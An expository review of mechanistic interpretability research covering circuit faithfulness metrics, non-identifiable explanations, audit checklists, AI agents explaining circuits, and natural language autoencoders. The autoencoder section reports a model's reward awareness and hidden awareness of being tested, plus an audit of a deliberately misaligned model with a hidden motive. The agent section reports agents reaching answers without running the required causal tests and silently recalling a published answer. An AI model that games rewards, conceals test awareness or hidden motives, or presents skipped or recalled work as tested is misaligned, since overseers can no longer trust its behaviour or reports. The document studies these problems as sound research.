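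Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by removing whole heads, which keeps every connection between the remaining heads, including those not in the circuit. When Miller and colleagues kept only the listed connections, the score rose to an average of close to 150%, according to their online summary, *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. The isolated circuit therefore preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Replacing the removed activity with activity from a single prompt, instead of an average over many, gave lower scores.

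Even the order of the arithmetic can change the score. In an invented example, the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. On real prompts, some individual scores exceeded 10,000%.

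Such extreme scores are weak evidence about the circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that the worst scores tend to come from prompts where the model's own behaviour is weak, so the calculation divides by a small number. Wu, Tonin and Cevher regard this kind of variation as largely harmless. Dividing by a small number does not explain why keeping connections instead of heads changes the score, since that choice changes which parts of the model stay active.

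Miller and colleagues argue that the type of ablation partly determines the task. Setting a component's activity to zero removes everything it contributes, including information that is the same in every prompt, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Replacing the activity with its average over similar prompts keeps that information. A circuit that passes a test using averages may therefore only be able to choose between two names when the averaged activity already supplies the information that a name is needed.

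Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on tiny transformers that researchers compile from a written program, so the correct circuit is known. In an earlier evaluation, three discovery algorithms had missed parts of these circuits. But that evaluation defined the correct circuit by setting activity to zero, while the algorithms replaced it with activity from other prompts. One of the missing edges carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt, so swapping in activity from another prompt could never reveal it. Once they matched the definition to the method and made all three algorithms work on edges, each one recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

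One reader of the online summary objected that a sufficiently clear question has a correct type of ablation, and the researchers agreed. This complicates the interpretation of Mahale's result, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency address different questions, and analyses that use them may disagree without either being wrong. The 59.4% that remains when the metric is fixed needs another explanation, and differences in circuit size provide part of it.

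### Many circuits for one mechanism

The main objection to Mahale's study is that different circuits may describe the same computation equally well. If a model has several interchangeable routes for a piece of information, an algorithm designed to find small circuits has to drop some of them. Tiny differences in the data may determine which ones it drops. The flip rate would then measure the algorithm's arbitrary choices rather than uncertainty about how the model works.

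*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) found evidence of this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model had to copy a word from earlier in a list, predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers sorted words into four groups by how common they were in the training data and added a control group with a natural mix. They extracted three circuits per group from each model, or 75 in total.

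The circuits were less specialised than they looked. In the largest model, two circuits from different groups overlapped by an average of only 37%, but two circuits from the same group overlapped by only 39%. Larger models had a larger share of edges that appeared for just one group, but such edges also helped the other groups. When Makou and colleagues added the edges found for only one group to a core of edges that all the groups shared, accuracy in the largest model rose by 0.756 on that group and by an average of 0.733 on the others, which is 97% as much.

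Makou and colleagues call the pattern phantom specialisation. In the four larger models, edges found for at least three of the five groups were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different parts of the model, and the same tests detected the difference.

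The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common ones, but circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. The shared core's accuracy also depended on the test, rising by up to 85 percentage points when the test kept every outgoing connection from the chosen parts instead of only the chosen edges. A researcher who used the looser test could have mistaken an incomplete core for a nearly complete circuit.

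Mahale tested the objection by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same IOI prompts right and wrong. They agreed on 60% of prompts. Since two accurate circuits will often agree by chance, Mahale also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two circuits are each right on 90% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of prompts. If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11. Mahale's circuits had a κ of 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right gave almost no information about which ones the other got right. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

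This reply is weaker than it appears, because the objection concerns circuits that can do the task. All of Makou and colleagues' circuits recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy, except those in the smallest model. In Mahale's study, accuracy was as low as 51% for small circuits, and a third of the surviving analyses produced circuits of only 10 edges. Many of these 10-edge circuits probably passed because removing ten important edges damages the model, even though ten edges can't do the task alone. Two circuits that are wrong about half the time may easily fail on different prompts, whatever mechanism the full model uses.

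For the largest circuits, accuracy was about 95% and agreement 92%, within the 78–93% range that Makou and colleagues found in their four larger models. κ was still close to zero, but with so few errors it depends on a small number of prompts. A better test would use only circuits that nearly match the full model, then exchange their edges as Makou and colleagues did. Their result doesn't answer the question for IOI, since they varied the words in a simple copying task rather than the seven choices in Mahale's grid.

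Some of the variation between circuits may come from the model itself. Wu, Tonin and Cevher compared circuits for individual prompts on subject–verb agreement, where GPT-2 small must choose a singular or plural verb. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, and the groups barely overlapped. The researchers conclude that different templates activate different circuits and that it may be impossible to find one circuit for the whole task. If Makou and colleagues are right, low overlap alone would not establish this.

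In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) traced the instability to an earlier stage. They calculated the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts and found that the effects varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Faster, approximate methods added more noise, and selecting a circuit from the scores could turn small differences in scores into large differences in structure. The random seed barely affected Mahale's claims, perhaps because claims about early or late layers are too coarse for such changes to affect them.

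### Whether a unique explanation exists

If several explanations fit the model perfectly, better data and agreed settings would not produce a single answer. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They used networks small enough to check every possible circuit.

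They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", then accept either. These methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps, so a researcher might hope to find out which one the network uses by looking inside it.

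Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits inside this network that computed XOR without error. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a sequence of logical steps, or more than 45,000 in total. The team then started instead with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose activity matched the steps. Both algorithms passed the strictest causal test, in 159 different arrangements.

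As the researchers increased the hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after about four. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They don't claim to have shown the same for large language models, where nobody can check every circuit. A language model might have fewer alternative circuits because it has to do far more with its parts than a network that only computes XOR, but it also has far more parts to combine.

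Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Physicists don't need to choose between two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to predict or change a model's behaviour could likewise use any explanation that works. But a good score isn't enough for someone who wants to know whether the model reached a decision through a particular step, because two explanations with equally good scores may differ on whether that step occurred.

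### Guidelines for an audit

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform to give outsiders a standard way to check interpretability claims. Researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that don't fit into a paper. Users would debate which practices should become guidelines, and auditors could trace a claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. One precedent is the list of minimum details that biologists report for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. The platform doesn't have a community of users yet.

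As an example, they offer a ten-step checklist for auditing a study based on activation patching. The auditor defines the behaviour, collects the code, prompts and seeds, and examines the test data. The auditor then checks that the corrupted prompts are realistic and actually change the behaviour, that the metric suits the hypothesis, and that the patched parts match the claim. After measuring the model with clean and corrupted prompts, the auditor reproduces some of the results and repeats them with other metrics, prompts and seeds. Finally, the auditor reviews the causal interpretation and records its limits.

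Lan and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short patient descriptions. The corrupted prompts are sound and the main plots are reproducible, but the study measures only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors switch to the logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent", several supposedly important parts of the model have almost no effect, or a negative one. The auditors reject the central claim and ask for the study to be repeated before any clinical use.

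The checklist works well here because the metric was a poor match for the claim. It gives less guidance when several metrics are defensible. Mahale's study amounts to the ninth step, repeating the analysis with other settings, on a very large scale. The checklist doesn't specify which alternatives an auditor has to try, or how much the result may change before the claim fails. It also gives an auditor no way to choose between explanations that pass every test, as in the XOR network.

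Under Mahale's 80% standard, a company would publish its list of defensible settings and its rule for turning circuits into claims, then report the share of analyses that support the most common claim. A regulator would not have to decide which setting is correct, but someone would still have to judge whether the list and the rule are reasonable. Adding several nearly identical methods to the list could raise the share without improving the evidence. A vaguer claim would also raise the share. Mahale's simplest claim for affected people reached 73%, and a statement that fits every possible circuit would reach 100% but give them no information.

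## AI agents and beginners given the same tools

If interpretability software contained the expertise needed to use it, an AI agent or a beginner should be able to explain a model about as well as an experienced researcher. Giving all three the same circuit and tools would test this directly. So far, researchers have mostly tested agents and beginners separately and on different tasks.

Language models can already group the features in an attribution graph and describe single neurons well enough to pass some demanding tests. Explaining a circuit is harder because the agent also has to design experiments that could prove its explanation wrong.

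### Circuits with known answers

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark from 84 small transformers. Like the tiny transformers that Miller and colleagues used, each one comes from a written program, here for a task such as counting or sorting. Further training then makes the weights look more like those of an ordinary model without changing what each part does. The programs therefore show the correct role of all 163 components in the circuits. The circuits average about two components each, and the largest has ten.

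The agent receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs, and works on one component at a time:

1. **Observe:** it writes and runs code to inspect the component's activity.
2. **Hypothesise:** it proposes a role for the component.
3. **Validate:** it plans an intervention, such as ablation or patching, runs it and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis.

If the result counts against the hypothesis, the agent proposes another, up to three in total. At the end, it gives each component one of five role tags, describes the role and states what the whole circuit does.

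One of the models calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", so it turns "c, x, a" into 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An agent saw that the first MLP's output differed in size between "x" and other tokens, and proposed that this MLP detects "x". It planned to swap the MLP's activity between the two kinds of token, in both directions, and check whether the fractions changed to match. Human raters judged this plan a complete test of the hypothesis.

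| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of planned tests, from 0 to 2 | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

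Two language models scored the descriptions and the accounts of the task, and the researchers kept the lower score. People rated the planned tests for only 17 components. The role tags are the easiest part, since an agent that always chose the most common tag would be right 44% of the time.

The three stronger models almost always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but nearly half of its code failed, often because of mistakes with array shapes or the interpretability library. Claude's code usually worked, but its plans more often left part of the hypothesis untested.

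One agent, studying a circuit that detects spam words, proposed that an MLP combined information from earlier tokens. It planned to patch the MLP at the spam words and ablate one neuron, but these experiments would not have tested the claim. An experienced researcher would probably have questioned the claim before running anything, because an MLP works on one position at a time, so attention must have brought in any information from earlier tokens.

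### Right answers without an experiment

An agent can get a good score on this benchmark without testing its explanation. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation stage, the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 described correctly fell only from 63% to 60%. Claude's share fell from 75% to 65% and Gemini's from 83% to 69%. An agent can infer the task from the examples alone, as with the fractions of "x".

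The researchers also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without requiring it to follow the three stages. It described the whole task correctly as often as the structured agent, although its descriptions of components were worse. The whole-task score did not show how it had reached its descriptions. When the researchers read its work, they found that it had carried out a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 cases it had relied on observation, and in the other four it had worked from the examples without loading the model.

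Skipping or misreading causal tests matters more in an ordinary language model, where many parts carry information about the answer without helping to produce it. Khan and colleagues tested the agents on ten components of Llama-3-8B that earlier work had linked to adding three numbers. The logit lens applies the model's final step to the activity at an intermediate layer to show which tokens that activity most resembles. Some of the ten components look important under the logit lens but have little causal effect.

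Of the ten components, Claude described the roles of eight correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini had given the best descriptions on the benchmark, but here it got one right and seven wrong, often because it treated a logit lens reading as evidence of a causal role. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, but Gemini's results show that success on small, tidy circuits may not carry over to a real model.

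### Matching a published explanation

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents reach the same conclusions as human researchers, and concluded that this way of evaluating them can be seriously misleading. It is an obvious test to use because most real circuits have no known correct explanation to check an agent's answer against.

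The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts and a list of the components in a published circuit. It could use the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns, and could write its own prompts. In each round, it analysed the latest results, listed three to five hypotheses and chose further experiments. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component before settling on a description. Claude then grouped components with similar functions.

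The researchers used six published analyses, including the circuit for the IOI task. GPT-5 judged which human explanation each of the agent's descriptions matched. The agent looked competitive, but so did a simpler system in which Claude wrote its descriptions in one pass from a fixed set of results, without choosing any experiments. Either the agent's own experiments added little, or the comparison could not detect what they added. The score covers only the final description, so an agent gets no credit for ruling out a plausible alternative.

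The human explanations could be wrong too. In Pythia-160M, earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 a previous token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that noticed this would lose marks under the original scoring.

Claude could also give one of the answers without seeing any results. When the researchers asked it about the IOI circuit, it listed the heads and what each one does. Its list matched Wang and colleagues' except for two extra heads in the group that detects duplicate tokens. During the experiments, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper, and its answers contained mistakes. The researchers could easily have missed that it could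 already give the answer if they had not asked.

To find out how much Claude relied on memory, they mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

Scrambling the results sharply reduced Claude's accuracy once α was above 0.7, so it was using them rather than just reciting the paper. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed. Claude may have been filling gaps from memory, or the real pattern may still have been visible through the noise. Khan and colleagues reduced the problem of recall from memory by using less familiar circuits and leaving out the two IOI tasks in their starting collection.

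### Swapping heads to check a grouping

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on human explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, giving one head the other's weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They swap the weights that decide where a head attends, then separately the weights that decide what it writes, and average the two effects:

distance = ½ (change from swapping where + change from swapping what)

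A grouping is good if heads are close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score expresses this for each head as

(*b* − *a*) / the larger of *a* and *b*

where *a* is the head's average distance to its own group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group. The table gives the average scores for five of the six circuits:

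| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random groupings, and human researchers did clearly better than both systems on three of the five circuits. Of the results here, this comes closest to measuring a gap between experts and agents. But it compares polished, published groupings with the average of repeated automatic runs, and a few of those runs scored at least as high as the published groupings.

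The measure tests only the grouping. An agent that put all the name movers together but described them as punctuation heads would still score well. Two heads might also do the same job with weights that are not interchangeable, perhaps because they read from different directions in the residual stream. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept.

### Thirteen beginners with the logit lens

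*PatchLens* describes a workshop its team held before designing the browser tool. The 13 participants were philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. They followed a tutorial on the logit lens, using Llama-3.1-8B, and then investigated a question of their own.

Nine of the ten who finished found signs of potentially interesting behaviour. One student, curious about gender stereotypes, wrote the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in several intermediate layers, but the model's final output was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Another student tested whether the model prepares a rhyme. The first prompt produced a common word that didn't rhyme, so the student revised it and then saw near-rhymes in the intermediate layers.

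The students had much more difficulty deciding what their results meant. The one who had found "steward" did not know what to conclude from it about the model's general behaviour. An experienced researcher would probably try other occupations, reverse the order of the pairs, and patch the layers where "steward" appears to see whether the model uses that information. Several students realised they needed an intervention like patching, but the workshop didn't offer one. Another student produced more graphs than they had time to read.

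Several students would not say how far to trust the method, or said that their trust came from talking to the workshop's leaders and not from the output. *PatchLens* attributes this to qualifications that experts add automatically but the software does not display. A logit lens reading shows what an activation resembles, which may not be what the model uses. When a patch has no effect, a researcher can use the result to plan the next experiment, but a beginner may not be able to tell whether the result is real or caused by a badly chosen prompt or a software fault. When ten other students tried an early version of the browser tool, two lost confidence in it after a stray space at the end of a prompt produced misleading results.

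The finished tool requires no programming. Users patch a cell by dragging it from one prompt's grid to another's, and the guided exercises use prompts that the developers have already checked. In a study of 61 non-experts, 21 of the 32 people using the tool wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29 using an existing tool that explains how transformers work. The comparison of what the two groups learned was inconclusive. The tool evidently makes experiments easier to run, but the study didn't measure how well people interpreted them. No experts did the same exercises, so neither study shows how large the gap between beginners and experts is.

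### A tool that answers in words

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6, remove a different obstacle, the need to interpret numbers and graphs. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's introduction for general readers, says that SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". Natural language autoencoders instead produce a few short paragraphs that anyone can read.

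One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector *h* into a description *z*, and another, the reconstructor, turns *z* back into a vector *ĥ*. Training reduces the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

which is the squared distance between the two vectors. The verbaliser earns a higher reward when its description leads to a closer match, and the reconstructor learns to make better use of the descriptions.

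A description can score well on this measure without being readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers began to produce garbled text while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They ask Opus to read a passage and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. The verbaliser therefore learns to produce plausible accounts of a model's thoughts before the main training begins, and it largely keeps their style afterwards. Reconstructions explain about 30–40% of the variance in the activations after the first stage, and 60–80% after the full training.

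A description with false details can still lead to a good reconstruction. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The chronicle's name still points the reconstructor towards Korean history, so the mistake may do little harm to the reconstruction. Because the verbaliser is a capable language model, it could also infer things that the activation does not contain.

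The researchers measured the problem by checking claims about the text itself. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were true more often than isolated ones. Removing a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so longer training is unlikely to solve the problem.

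Nobody can check a claim about what a model is thinking against the text in this way. The researchers looked for independent evidence instead:

| What the descriptions suggested | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|
| Claude answered an English message in Russian because it took the user for a Russian speaker | They replaced "vodka" with "champagne" and still got Russian, then found training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers |
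| Claude reported 491 when a calculation tool returned 492, because it had already worked out the answer | An attribution graph showed features for numbers ending in 91 before the tool was called, and more attention to the earlier answer |
| Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit" | They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and added the resulting change in the vector to the model, which altered the rhyme about half the time |
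| Claude knew that even numbers would earn a reward | They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the same way, and Claude gave more odd numbers |

The training data is the most convincing of these checks because it would explain the Russian answer even if the method were unreliable. The edits to the descriptions are weaker evidence because a vector can change an answer without being part of how the model normally produces it, as the dispute over subspace patching showed. The "mouse" edit may also have just made the word "mouse" more likely. The "penalty" edit avoids that problem, but the researchers could not reliably reproduce the underlying behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

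To study hidden awareness of being tested, the researchers varied how likely Claude was to suspect a test. The share of transcripts whose descriptions mentioned such suspicions generally moved in the expected direction. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged two, both conversations about designing tests. They trust the measure for comparing conditions but not for estimating how strongly Claude believes it is in a test.

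Using the method well still takes judgment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read for repeated themes, discount specific details and choose another method to check the result. They also have to choose a layer. In their audit of a deliberately misaligned model, descriptions from a layer just before the middle mentioned the model's hidden motive, while descriptions from a later layer did not. AI agents with the tool did well in that audit, but agents that could search the right part of the training data succeeded without the tool. The audit doesn't show whether human beginners would treat the descriptions with enough caution.

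### AI agents choosing experiments

Deciding what to test next is a large part of research taste, and AI agents are now better than human experts at some versions of this task. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 experts open-ended AI research problems. The model or expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote and ran the code for everyone. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one powerful processor.

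The main score compares the computing time the best expert and the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model would score 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 across the tasks, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This score has doubled about every three months since December 2025. GPT-5.4, one of the models in Khan and colleagues' benchmark, scored only 0.21. The newest agents may therefore be considerably better at explaining circuits than the ones in that benchmark.

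It is unclear whether any of the eight tasks involves interpretability. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that future models can't learn the answers. Their partial list of subjects includes selecting training data, training language models, modelling human preferences and defending models against adversarial prompts, but not interpretability.

Interpretability research also rarely has the clear numerical score that every TasteVal task provides. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had not attempted the harder version. Still, an agent trying to explain a circuit would be closer to the hidden-scoring condition, since it would have to decide for itself what counts as progress.

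The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In interpretability, an agent that rarely repeats its experiments could end up explaining a pattern that would disappear with another set of prompts.

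TasteVal doesn't test the choice of a research problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other about 77% of the time. One reader of the post objected that people seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models had also used few resources. The test also treats the researchers' preferences as correct, without checking which proposals led to useful work.

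### What is known about how experts work

There appears to be no published study in which outsiders systematically interview interpretability researchers or observe them at work, so the evidence on their judgment is mostly their own testimony. Olah and Jermyn offer heuristics they have found useful, and Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how the Google DeepMind team narrows down a list of possible projects. These accounts are informative, but people often can't say exactly which cues they respond to, and researchers may remember their successful hunches better than their failed ones.

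Interviews may add to this evidence. Northeastern University's *Exempt Study Participant Information Sheet* (2025) invites researchers in interpretability and other fields to discuss their projects and the difficulties they have with the methods. Three of the study's four investigators also worked on *PatchLens*. The interviews would cover more people than the existing essays do, but like the essays, they would rely on researchers' own accounts of their work.

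TasteVal recorded every experiment its experts proposed, which gives some idea of what observation could add. The best human attempts averaged about 49 proposed experiments, compared with 24 for Opus 5.5. Experts usually changed one thing at a time and were quicker to abandon an idea partway, while Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment. Every expert also asked an assistant how the coding was going, typically 28 times per attempt, whereas nearly a third of the model runs included no questions. Jaffe and Sherburn could see these habits without asking anyone to describe them. A similar record of interpretability researchers explaining one of Khan and colleagues' circuits would show which checks they run and which of those the agents leave out.
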